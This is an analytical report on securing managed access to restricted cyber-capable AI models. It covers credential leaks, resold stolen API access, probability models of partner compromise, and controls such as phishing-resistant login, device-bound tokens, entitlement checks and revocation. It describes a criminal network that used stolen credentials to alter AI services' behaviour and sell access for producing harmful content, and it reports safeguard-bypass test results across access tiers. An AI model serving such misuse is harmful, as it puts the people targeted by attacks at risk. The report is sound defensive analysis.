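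The two oldest cases date from a time when developers were more willing to hand over weights. Meta gave LLaMA to approved researchers under a research licence, as VentureBeat reported, and the model leaked within days of its announcement. Two US senators complained in a letter to Meta that its protections had been minimal, and asked how many researchers it had approved and whether it had considered offering the model through an API instead. Senator Josh Hawley's office reproduced the letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

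The senators were right to ask about an API. Once the researchers had the weights, the licence was the main thing stopping them from publishing the model, and only one of them had to break it for the model to become public.

In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a Mistral model on Hugging Face that performed almost as well as GPT-4 on at least one test. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat. The leaked version was quantised, or compressed to run on less powerful computers.

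Mistral had watermarked the model. A developer that gives each customer a different watermark can work out whose copy has leaked, but it is unclear whether Mistral did this or how it identified the customer. A watermark may deter an employee who expects to be caught, but it can't undo a leak. Mensch described the leaked model as old and apparently did not ask for its removal, suggesting only that the person who posted it might credit Mistral. A developer would have much more reason to worry about a leaked model that finds serious flaws in every major operating system.

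Partners in Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber programmes have no copy of the model weights, so they cannot leak them. The risk of a leak is greater for biological tools, since Carter and Butchello's framework lets some users receive the full model.

### Access shared on purpose

In November 2024 a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, opened it to the public in protest. They accused the company of using them as unpaid testers and publicity (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*). Digital Trends reported that the artists had used login tokens to build a public web page where anyone could make videos. Visitors did not need an account or token of their own, because the page sent their requests using the artists' tokens.

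OpenAI cut off access after about three hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Artists briefly leak access to OpenAI’s Sora video generator* (2024). It apparently did so by blocking all early users, including those who had not joined the protest. This stopped the leak quickly, but a hospital or power company would suffer much more from losing a security tool because another partner had broken the rules.

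The testers had promised not to disclose confidential details, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), but some broke that promise publicly. They wanted attention, which made the leak easy to find. An employee who quietly let a few friends use a partner's account would be much harder to notice, and OpenAI's present ban on passing other people's requests through an account would not prevent this without some technical check.

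### Keys published by accident

On 13 July 2025 an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a US government cost-cutting body, uploaded a script to the code-sharing site GitHub. The script contained a private API key for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Philippe Caturegli, of the security consultancy Seralys, told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the key gave access to at least 52 models.

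The code disappeared from GitHub soon after Caturegli emailed the employee, but the key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity published its article. Deleting the code stops new visitors from finding the key there, but anyone who has already copied the key can use it until xAI disables it.

The leak may have come from a customer or a former insider. The employee had previously worked for several of Musk's companies, and KrebsOnSecurity does not report where the key came from. If xAI issued it for government work, a customer failed to protect it. If it dated from an earlier job, xAI also failed to cancel it when that job ended.

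xAI had already had a similar leak of its own. In an earlier article, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that a member of xAI's technical staff had published a key to at least 60 private models, some of them unreleased and some apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. (The July article calls this person a DOGE employee, which conflicts with the original report.) GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for exposed keys, had warned the staff member on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly. The exposure window was therefore at least 59 days, although nobody has reported that an attacker used the key.

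The automatic warning had gone to the person who made the mistake, and that person either missed it or did not act on it. A partner in a managed access programme needs such warnings to reach someone who can cancel the key, even at a weekend. The developer should get them too, so that it can cut off the key if the partner is slow to respond. It would also have helped if each xAI key had given access only to the models its owner was using.

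### Stolen keys and resold access

Accidentally published keys are more dangerous when someone is collecting them. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group that gathered customers' credentials from public sources and used them to get into accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. The group altered what the services would do and sold access, with instructions for making harmful content. Buyers used this access to create sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

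Microsoft divides the network it calls Storm-2139 into those who made the tools, those who adapted and supplied them, and those who used them. Some suppliers offered different levels of service at different prices. An anonymous tip sent to Microsoft's lawyers claimed one of the services had more than 3,500 users. That number is unverified, and the tip may have come from a rival in the group.

Reselling makes it harder for a developer to see who is using its model, because the requests arrive with a genuine customer's credentials and the customer gets the bill. If the developer cancels one stolen key, the seller can switch buyers to another. Microsoft therefore took legal action against the sellers as well. It sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 it named four of the defendants, who it said were in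 Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. These are Microsoft's allegations in a civil case. The seizure disrupted the group, and suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, but Microsoft did not claim to have ended the trade.

Resold access has since become part of ordinary cybercrime. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to a passage quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The passage does not show how many attackers buy stolen access and how many run an open model themselves.

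The NCSC warned that AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Sellers of stolen keys can therefore find new ones more easily, just as more attackers want to buy them. A partner that finds an old key in a public script should assume that somebody has already copied it.

Neither Microsoft nor the NCSC describes anyone selling access to a restricted cyber model. Such access would be worth more than an ordinary key. In a test by OpenAI, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of a set of complex hacking requests, compared with 1.5% for the general model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. Much of the gap probably comes from the general model refusing to help, but an attacker with a stolen Daybreak Red credential would also avoid those refusals.

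### Protecting what partners find

An attacker can exploit a partner's list of unpatched flaws without ever using the model, which leaves no trace in the developer's logs. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Anyone who had read Mozilla's list before the fixes came out would have had several ways to attack Firefox users.

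The length of a partner's list of unpatched flaws depends on how quickly it finds flaws and how long it takes to fix them. If a partner confirms 50 a week and takes six weeks on average to fix each one, it has about 300 on file at any time. If the model helps it find 100 a week and the repair time stays the same, the list grows to about 600. The repair time will probably get longer, because the same programmers have twice as much to do. Faster discovery therefore gives anyone who steals the list more flaws to exploit, unless the partner also speeds up its repairs.

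Developers are already repairing software flaws on a very large scale. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) covers a speech in which the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand flaws in October 2026. Restricted models may not have found most of these flaws, but the people who found or fixed them generally knew about them before the public did and had to keep the details safe until a patch was ready.

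Delinea is examining software that controls access to its customers' other systems, so a single flaw there could expose many of them. Flaws can also be more dangerous in combination. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* says that GPT-5.6-Cyber reportedly found two unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and that an attacker could have used them together. Google later fixed one of them. A partner that protects only the entries marked "critical" may leave unprotected the entry for a minor flaw that would complete an attack.

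The partner cannot always keep the details of a flaw to itself. When it finds one in somebody else's software, it normally tells the maintainer privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. The maintainer may be a volunteer with an ordinary email account. Delinea also plans to share confirmed findings and repair methods with other Glasswing members. This could help them fix the same mistake in their own code, but it puts the information in more places. Sharing the general pattern first, and the exact details only after a patch is out, would keep much of the benefit.

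A partner's most useful internal step is probably to keep unpatched flaws out of its general bug tracker and let each programmer see only the ones they are fixing. Working attack code needs even tighter control. The partner may need it briefly to prove that a flaw is real, but can often delete it once the patch has passed its tests.

There is no public report of anyone stealing findings from a Glasswing or Daybreak partner. Mozilla has had security findings stolen before, though, in a case that did not involve AI. In 2015 it disclosed that an attacker had got into a privileged account on its bug tracker and read reports of 53 severe flaws. The account's owner had apparently reused a password from another website that had been breached. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of the flaws when the attacker learned of them, but ten were still open, and it believed the attacker had used one to collect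 private data from Firefox users. The earliest confirmed access was in September 2014, about a year before the disclosure. In response, Mozilla required a second proof of identity from everyone with access to sensitive security bugs, and reduced the number of privileged users and what each could do.

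## How risk grows with the number of organisations

Project Glasswing grew from about 50 partners to about 200 in two months, and Anthropic's access programme now also accepts individuals. Each new partner is another place where an attacker might find a working credential. A simple probability model shows how quickly the risk grows with the number of partners, and why that number is only one factor.

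### The chance of at least one compromise

Let p be the chance that an attacker gains use of the model through a particular partner in a given year. The chance that the partner stays safe that year is 1 − p. If n partners all have the same p and compromises are independent, the chance that all of them stay safe is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1%, the chance is about 39% for 50 partners and 87% for 200. It passes 50% at 69 partners. The 1% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

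| Yearly chance for each partner | 50 partners | 200 partners | 1,000 partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 1% | 39% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 92% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A developer that wants to go from 50 partners to 200 without raising the overall chance above 39% needs to get p down to about 0.25%, which is about a quarter of the maximum p for 50 partners.

Real partners differ in how secure they are, and one weak partner can add more risk than many strong ones. Adding one organisation with a 20% yearly chance of compromise to the original 50 raises the total risk from 39% to 52%, about as much as adding 22 ordinary partners. Attackers also look for the weakest partner, which the formula does not account for.

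### When partners share a supplier

Compromises are not independent if partners rely on the same supplier, as Mercor's and Irregular's customers did. Suppose all 50 partners use one login provider, and each year there is a 2% chance that a breach of that provider exposes them all. The chance of a year without an incident falls from 0.605 to 0.605 × 0.98, or 0.593, so the chance of at least one incident rises only from about 39% to 41%.

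The expected number of exposed organisations, meaning the average over many such years, rises much more. It is 0.5 (50 × 1%) without the shared provider, which adds 1 (50 × 2%) for a total of about 1.5. The provider accounts for two thirds of the expected exposure, but a developer that tracked only the chance of an incident would hardly notice its effect.

If each partner had a separate provider with the same 2% risk, that average would still be about 1.5, but the chance of at least one incident would be 78%. An attacker who only wants to use the model needs just one working credential, so 50 separate providers would make that attack more likely to succeed. A shared provider would make the response harder, because a single breach could force the developer to cut off all 50 partners at once while each checks whether its list of unpatched flaws has leaked.

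### How the assumptions compare with measured rates

Nobody has published how often attackers reach a restricted model through a partner. The nearest substitute is the general rate of security incidents. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), sponsored by the US government's cybersecurity agency, estimates that a typical organisation has a 9.3% chance of a significant incident each year. Its sector estimates include 4.5% for utilities and 11.2% for manufacturing.

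These figures count incidents of any kind, including ransomware and accidental leaks, and most would probably not let anyone use a restricted model. The assumed 1% corresponds to about one incident in nine doing so. If only one in a hundred did, p would be about 0.09%, close to the top row of the table. The study also found that stolen login details played a part in 43% to 60% of incidents over the past decade. Because managed access programmes depend on logins, this is a reason to doubt the lowest estimates.

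The 9.3% is an upper-bound estimate. Cyentia Institute did not know how many organisations exist, so it divided by the number in its database of past incidents, which leaves out organisations that have never had one. However, companies with more than $100 billion in annual revenue, including several of Glasswing's first partners, were about 3.5 times as likely as the median organisation to have an incident. Joining a well-known programme may also attract attackers who would otherwise have ignored the company.

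Statistics about suppliers are easier to misread. SecurityScorecard, which sells security ratings, reported in 2023 that 98% of organisations had a relationship with a supplier that had suffered a breach in the previous two years. This figure includes any breach at a supplier, whether or not it affected the customer. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, up 60% on the year before. Because this is a share of breaches that happened, it cannot replace the 2% in the model, but it suggests that a developer should not treat suppliers as a minor risk.

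Cyentia Institute's *2025 Ripples Across the Risk Surface* (2025) comes closer, because it counts incidents that spread from one firm to others. It covers more than 1,500 such incidents between 2008 and 2024, which affected over 12,000 firms downstream, or about eight per incident. These incidents were much rarer than those at a single firm. A breach that exposed all 50 partners would therefore be unusually large, and the 2% may be too high for most suppliers, though it is less clearly too high for a login provider that many large companies use.

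### Why detection matters

If a developer has 200 partners and each has a 1% chance of an incident per year (p), it should expect an average of two incidents a year. The Discord group reportedly used Mythos Preview for about 14 days before Bloomberg's report. If each incident lasts that long, outsiders have access for an average of 28 days a year. If the developer cuts off each intruder within a day, the average is at most 2 days.

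Fifty partners would have an average of half an incident a year, or 7 days of exposure if each incident takes 14 days to detect. By this measure, a programme with 200 partners that detects incidents in one day is safer than one with 50 partners that takes two weeks. A developer worried about growth may therefore gain more from improving monitoring than from turning applicants away.

The calculation treats every day as equally harmful, which is too simple. Cutting off access after one day may be too late to stop an intruder who can get a working attack from the model overnight. Averages also hide the effect of long, undetected intrusions. An intruder who goes unnoticed for a year adds about as many days of exposure as 26 two-week incidents.

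None of this works for stolen weights, because the developer cannot revoke them. Discovering the theft after a day is hardly better than discovering it after a month. The relevant risk is the chance of at least one theft while the model is still dangerous, and it grows each year. If the developer and two cloud hosts each hold a copy, and each has a 1% yearly chance of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft over three years is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9%. A third host would raise it to about 11%. Adding 150 partners that only send requests to the model would barely change it, because they hold no copy.

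### What Glasswing's partners have achieved

The risk may be worth taking if partners use the model to make software safer. According to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026), partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. More than 33,000 flaws have so far been rated critical or high in severity. These figures come from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as high.

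There is much less evidence about repairs. Fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Anthropic publishes a separate ledger for open-source software, which anyone may inspect and volunteers often maintain. Patrick Garrity analysed the ledger in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). On 2 November Anthropic reported 37,966 findings, of which the ledger marked 217, or about 0.6%, as fixed. Over the previous eight weeks, findings had increased by 11,813 and fixes by 15.

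The ledger probably misses some repairs. Garrity has traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed in the ledger, and Anthropic warned in May that maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. But even if the ledger misses many repairs, most of the findings would still be unrepaired. Many may also be wrong or unimportant. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Anthropic puts its overall rate of valid findings at 94.2%. Results from one project cannot refute that rate, but Garrity doubts that it accounts properly for duplicates and withdrawn reports.

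People who can change their own code seem to do much better at patching it. Anthropic said in May that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It said the contrast with open-source software arose because these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers, some of whom had asked Anthropic to slow down.

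This success with a public model also raises the question of how much the restricted one adds. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but there is evidence that it is. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks. The Firefox comparison does not isolate the model's contribution, because the browser versions differed and perhaps the amount of effort did too, but a tenfold difference is hard to explain by effort alone.

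### Who should get access

The case for more partners is that attackers choose their targets, and they can choose a little-known hospital or water company. Such organisations often run software that no large company will ever check. Leaving them out does harm even if they already use AI, because Anthropic's public models block most cyber work, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

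The argument for admitting few organisations is that the benefits are very uneven. When a company that makes an operating system fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. The thousandth partner is more likely to protect mainly itself, yet may bring as much risk as the first. Adding searchers may also do little good where repairs are the bottleneck. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670. Garrity had warned that this would happen, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find the same flaw.

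Limiting access to a few organisations also has political drawbacks. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that restrictions decided by a few American companies and officials leave other countries dependent on choices they cannot influence, and may push them towards open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It also warns that focusing on the most advanced models can distract from basic measures such as secure logins. Many of the failures at developers and their suppliers in 2026 were lapses in such basic measures.

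A developer can spread the benefits of a model without giving everyone a credential. *Cybersecurity Professionals First*, from the software industry group BSA, proposes giving trusted defenders early access and then bringing the model's abilities to everyone else through existing security products. In the earlier example of a security firm with 500 customers, a p of 1% gives a 1% chance of a compromise in a year if only the firm holds credentials, against 99% if all 501 organisations do. BSA represents companies that would sell such products, but by this calculation its proposal does lower the chance of a compromise. But the security firm also becomes a shared supplier, and a breach there could reveal flaws in all 500 customers' systems.

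A developer can also give newer partners a less dangerous version of the model. Todd reports Anthropic's results from a test of multi-stage attacks on each tier of its programme. In Defense Access, the broadest tier, safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attempts. In Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model succeeded in 34. A stolen Defense Access credential is therefore much less useful to an attacker, and the developer can issue more of them for the same risk. Real intruders may get round the safeguards more often than the test attacks did, so the difference could be smaller in practice.

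Wider access therefore makes most sense for organisations that maintain important code and have the staff to repair it. Many others can get much of the benefit at lower risk from a security firm's service or the more limited tier.

### How long restriction can last

Another objection is that the risk will not last long, because open-weight models trail the leading restricted ones by some months. Once attackers can download a model as good as Mythos Preview, they gain nothing by stealing a partner's login to Mythos Preview. BSA agrees that "frontier status is inherently temporary" and wants the restrictions on a model to end promptly when near-equivalents become available.

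The size of the gap is uncertain. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for its open-weight models, launched Kimi K3. It matched or beat Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. One benchmark is weak evidence of hacking ability. RUSI found in June that some open-weight models were closing in on the leaders in cyber tests, but that closed models were still better at the hardest part, working out how to exploit a flaw. RUSI also noted that the often-cited lag of months rests on disputed data. In June Anthropic expected rivals to catch up in six to twelve months, a period that began at the start of December.

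If attackers would soon have a similar model anyway, a leak does less lasting damage. But defenders outside the programme also have less time to prepare, which strengthens the case for admitting them early. If attackers would need longer to get a similar model, a leak gives them a longer advantage, and the developer has more reason to be selective. The programme is still useful when the gap is short, because developers keep producing stronger models that need their own restrictions, even though each restriction may expire within a year.

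Anthropic's ledger suggests that defenders have so far used little of the delay to repair open-source software. Partners may have done much better with their own code, but outsiders cannot tell until more partners disclose how many flaws they have patched.

Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws traced to Anthropic. Todd adds that the exploitation rate for AI-discovered flaws in the first half of 2026, 14 out of 1,061, was roughly the same as for vulnerabilities overall. These figures are mildly reassuring about the flaws that defenders have published, but they do not show what an intruder with the model could do with flaws that only the intruder knows about.

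## Technical controls on who can use a restricted model

Partners, contractors and suppliers will sometimes lose a password, key or token. The harm this causes depends largely on the developer's servers, which can require more than a correct credential. These checks start at login and continue after the model has answered.

### Phishing-resistant login

Many companies protect logins with a password and a six-digit code from the user's phone. An attacker can defeat both with a fake login page that forwards the victim's password and code to the real site within seconds. The code is still valid, so the real site logs the attacker in.

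A security key prevents attackers from using a fake login page to get into a user's account. When a user registers a key with a website, it creates two mathematically linked numbers: a private key, which stays on the device, and a public key, which goes to the website. At each login, the site sends a random number, and the browser adds the address of the page the user is visiting. The device signs both with its private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key. On a fake page the address is wrong, so the attacker gets no usable signature even if the page fools the user. Passkeys use the same method, but many are software on a phone or in a password manager.

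Users have to carry a security key and keep a spare, and anyone who loses both needs a fallback way to log in, which is the main weakness. If the account still accepts codes by text message, or the help desk resets logins for callers who sound convincing, an attacker will try those routes. OpenAI's Advanced Account Security setting lets users switch off the weaker fallback methods, according to FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*. Passkeys that sync between a user's devices are only as safe as the cloud account that stores them.

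After a user logs in, the site issues a session token. Malware on the user's computer can copy that token however secure the login was, so the site needs controls beyond the login page.

### Short-lived credentials

A program can't press a security key, so it usually identifies itself with an API key that works until someone cancels it. Anthropic's alternative is Workload Identity Federation, in which "workload" means a program or automated job. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes three steps:

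1. The customer's cloud host or login system gives the program a signed statement of which program it is.
2. The program sends the statement to Anthropic, which checks the signature and compares the contents with rules the customer has written.
3. Anthropic returns a token that acts for one service account, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person.

The token lasts an hour by default, and customers can choose any lifetime from 60 seconds to 24 hours. AWS offers short-term keys for Claude that last 12 hours by default. A thief who copies a credential at a random moment can use it, on average, for half its lifetime, which is three and a half days for a key that the customer replaces weekly and 30 minutes for a one-hour token.

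The main drawbacks of workload identity federation for customers are the set-up work and the dependence on their identity system. If that system goes down, their programs soon lose access. Small customers can use the method too. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) gives the example of a two-person startup that uses GitHub's automation service as its identity system.

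Short token lifetimes do little against a thief who stays on the machine and collects each new token. The arrangement also fails if an attacker can forge the signed statement. Hackers similarly forged login tokens in 2023 after obtaining a Microsoft signing key. If the rule accepts any program in the company instead of one named job, an attacker needs to compromise only the weakest program.

If Anthropic's software finds an API key, it uses the key instead of federation, without any warning. A company can therefore set up short-lived tokens, see everything working, and still be using its old key. Anthropic's migration steps end with deleting that key, and until the company does so, a stolen copy still works.

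### Why a copied key works for a thief

An API key is a bearer credential. The server accepts it from anyone who presents it, because it checks only that the string is correct and cannot tell a copy from the original. Anthropic's one-hour tokens are also bearer credentials. A thief has less time to use one, but until it expires it works from anywhere Anthropic accepts requests.

A device-bound credential pairs an access token with a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The device creates the key inside a security chip designed never to release it, and the developer's server ties the token to the matching public key. For every request, the device uses the private key to sign the address it is contacting, the time and a fingerprint of the token. The server refuses the request if the signature is missing, old or already used.

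DPoP, an internet standard published in 2023, works similarly but doesn't require a security chip. If a program keeps the private key in an ordinary file, a thief can copy the file along with the token.

Binding credentials to a device is harder to set up than giving them a short lifetime, because every program has to sign every request and many cloud jobs run on a different machine each time. It also fails if malware takes control of the device and uses its chip to sign requests. The attacker then has access only while controlling that device, but the requests are harder to spot because they come from the expected computer.

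Anthropic's *Authentication* lists one partial safeguard. For iPhone and Mac apps, Anthropic can issue a short-lived token only to a genuine installation of the customer's registered app, which makes it hard for a thief to obtain new tokens on another machine.

### Limits on network location

A server can also check where a request comes from. The customer registers its internet addresses, and the developer refuses requests from any others, as OpenAI does by default for GPT-6 Cyber. This would stop most people who find a key in a public script from using it.

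If access is limited to registered network addresses, staff who work from home have to connect through the company's network first, and cloud programs may need a fixed address. The check doesn't stop an attacker who has broken into the company and sends requests from inside its network. It also can't distinguish between firms that share one registered address through a common supplier.

Anthropic's two stricter access tiers, Red Team and Specialized, require controls on outbound connections from a customer's machines. These controls can stop malware from sending a stolen credential or a list of flaws to an attacker. They can also keep an AI agent from contacting systems it doesn't need to reach. They don't stop a thief who already has the credential from using it elsewhere.

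### The entitlement check

After the server accepts the credential, it runs the entitlement check. A strict check allows a request only if the account is active, the person or program belongs to an approved workspace, and that workspace has an unexpired grant for the requested model. The server refuses all other requests, including those for models that nobody had considered when the developer wrote the rule.

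This control would have mattered most if, as seems likely, a general right to evaluate models let the contract worker reach Mythos Preview. However, someone has to update the grants whenever a project or job changes, and a tester loses a day of work if nobody has done so before a new assignment starts.

Anthropic doesn't let customers attach its cyber programme to the default workspace, so an administrator has to decide who gets access. On Team plans, however, access covers every user, so a company cannot limit it to its security staff. Anthropic allows those plans only the lowest tier.

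Red Team and Specialized customers may add only people on the team named in their application, and every administrator of the organisation counts towards the tier's limit on users. If a customer exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access to the programme until it is back within it. This prevents customers from ignoring the limit, but adding one administrator too many could cut off the whole team during a test.

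An entitlement check can't correct wrongly granted access or detect a friend using an approved person's laptop. It has to cover every route to the model. Anthropic lets a customer link up to ten Google Cloud projects or AWS accounts, and an administrator who removes access in one place may forget to remove it in another.

### Usage limits

A usage limit caps how much an account can use a model in a given time. It slows anyone who needs many answers, whether they own the account or stole it. The clearest example is a company attempting distillation, which means training its own model on another model's output.

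Distillers get round usage limits by opening more accounts. If each account may send 1,000 requests a day, 500 fraudulent accounts can send half a million requests a day without any one exceeding its limit. Identity checks in a managed access programme make it harder to open that many accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, on early evidence, that new defences have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. At the same level of effort, a campaign that once took a month would take ten months with a 90 percent cut and more than eight years with a 99 percent cut. The estimate doesn't isolate the effect of usage limits.

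Usage limits are much weaker against someone who wants a single working attack on one company, since that may take only a night of use. They can also hinder the best partners, because scanning a large codebase takes many requests. A developer could base each partner's limit on the project it has described and raise it on request. A credential stolen from a small partner would then reach its limit sooner than one stolen from a large partner.

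### Logging and anomaly detection

A useful log entry records which person or program made a request, to which model, when and from where. It may also include the prompt and the answer. With Workload Identity Federation, Anthropic records every request against a particular service account, whereas if 30 evaluators share a key, they look like one user. Logging doesn't block access, but a developer needs it to notice an intruder and work out what they did.

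Anomaly detection compares new activity with an account's usual behaviour. It might flag a login from a new country, a sudden jump in request volume, or a first request for a model outside the user's normal work. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), recent misuse has included the theft of business customers' credentials, which is hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

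False alarms are the main drawback of intruder detectors. Suppose 200 partners have 50 users each, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of these 10,000 users every day, producing 100 false alarms. If there is one intruder, and the detector has a 90% chance of catching them, fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Requiring a second, independent signal of the same quality cuts false alarms to about one a day, but lowers the chance of catching the intruder to 81%.

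Partners can help spot unauthorised use because they know things the developer doesn't, such as when a bank's analyst is on holiday. Anthropic's *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* explains how customers can send records of their Claude use to the monitoring software they already have.

### Revocation

To end someone's access, a developer has to cancel the credential, any sessions already open, and the means of getting new ones. Closing a login often does only part of this, so a session may continue or a program may keep renewing its tokens.

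Short-lived tokens expire unless they are renewed. Anthropic also limits a token's life to twice the time left on the signed statement used to obtain it, with a minimum of one minute. If a program presents a statement with ten minutes left, the token lasts at most 20 minutes, even if the customer has set a longer life. A program that loses its identity in the customer's systems therefore soon loses access to the model, without anyone at Anthropic having to act.

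The fastest way to revoke access is to check every request against a list of cancelled credentials. The system that does this can break, so the developer has to decide in advance whether to refuse or accept requests when it does. Refusing them all could leave a hospital without its security tool during an attack, while accepting them could let an intruder back in. For a restricted model, refusing requests is usually the safer default, with an emergency procedure for partners who can prove who they are.

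### One copied credential, two outcomes

Suppose a contractor is evaluating Model A, an ordinary unreleased model. The developer has also restricted Model B because of its hacking abilities. At 18:00 on a Friday, malware copies the contractor's stored credential and sends it to a thief.

If the stolen credential is a long-lived key to an account that can use every unreleased model, the thief can use Model B from a program at home, and the server will accept the key. The contractor's login closes when the assignment ends on Wednesday, but the key still works because nobody had linked it to the contractor. The thief keeps access until someone notices, perhaps because of an unexpected bill.

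Now suppose the credential is a device-bound token, issued at 17:30 for one hour, and the server checks entitlement to each model separately. The thief's first request has no valid signature, so the server refuses it. The server can also raise an alarm, because a genuine token without a valid signature is strong evidence of theft. If the malware lets the thief operate the contractor's laptop, requests for Model A will succeed, but the server will still refuse requests for Model B because the contractor isn't entitled to use it.

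| Credential and check | Model A | Model B | When access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key for all models | Works | Works | When someone cancels the key |
| One-hour bearer token, per-model check | Works | Refused | 18:30 |
| One-hour device-bound token, per-model check | Refused | Refused | It never begins |
| The same token, with the thief controlling the laptop | Works | Refused | When the thief loses the laptop or the contractor's login closes |

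The per-model check does the most to protect Model B. But in the last case, if the contractor were approved for Model B, the check would let the thief through, and only monitoring could reveal the intrusion.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

The verification programme that Anthropic expanded on 6 October 2026 sets different requirements for each tier. In the table below, multi-factor authentication means a login that needs a second proof of identity.

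| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Photo ID for individuals, business verification for organisations | Business verification and evidence of the team's testing work | Business verification, proof of authority to test critical systems, and a review with the US government |
| Login | Multi-factor, and phishing-resistant from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant, with single sign-on |
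| API keys | Replaced every seven days, and banned from 15 December 2026 | Seven-day replacement or a ban (instructions conflict) | Seven-day replacement or a ban (instructions conflict) |
| Accounts and staff | No equivalent rule | Company-domain accounts and background checks | Company-domain accounts and background checks |
| Devices and network | No equivalent rule | Company-controlled devices and outbound network controls | The same, plus managed devices with malware protection |
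| Data retention | Required unless exempt | Required unless exempt | Required unless exempt |

Individuals may also have to take a live selfie. For the Red Team and Specialized tiers, Anthropic tells applicants on its help page to replace API keys every seven days, but tells administrators to turn keys off. The second instruction probably takes precedence, because a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements.

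Automatic enforcement is valuable because it doesn't rely on applicants' attestations. Anthropic's servers can detect whether a workspace allows API keys, but not whether a company has checked its employees' backgrounds, so applicants attest to controls like background checks themselves.

The December deadline matters because Defense Access is likely to have the most users, and therefore the most credentials at risk. Until then, a member with a weekly key and an ordinary six-digit code meets the rules. Anthropic's safeguards block most attack work in that tier, which makes the delay easier to defend. A larger gap is that the new deadline may not apply to some of the earliest approved access, because Anthropic states that existing members keep the models they already use, and the corresponding security requirements, under their current terms.

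Since 1 June 2026, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive cyber models to turn on Advanced Account Security. Organisations can provide an attestation instead. At launch, the setting accepted software passkeys as well as physical keys, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys*. Yubico, which supplies physical keys to OpenAI's users, says that a requirement for hardware-backed authentication has since taken effect.

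Anthropic has stricter rules on API keys than OpenAI. OpenAI still lets Daybreak customers' programs use them, although the address limit for GPT-6 Cyber makes a copied key much less useful. The two companies' rules for firms that serve customers are harder to compare, because OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program* gives no specific rules on logins, keys or retention.

Neither company's published rules require device-bound credentials for API requests. Anthropic's ban on keys will shorten how long a thief can use a stolen credential, but the tokens that replace keys will still work on a thief's computer until they expire.

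### The case against keeping logs

The developer's logs can hold partners' code and the model's descriptions of flaws in that code, so in a programme with 200 partners, one set of logs could reveal weaknesses at all 200 organisations. Hurel and colleagues include data minimisation, or keeping as little information as possible, among the principles for secure access, and keeping a full log of prompts conflicts with that principle.

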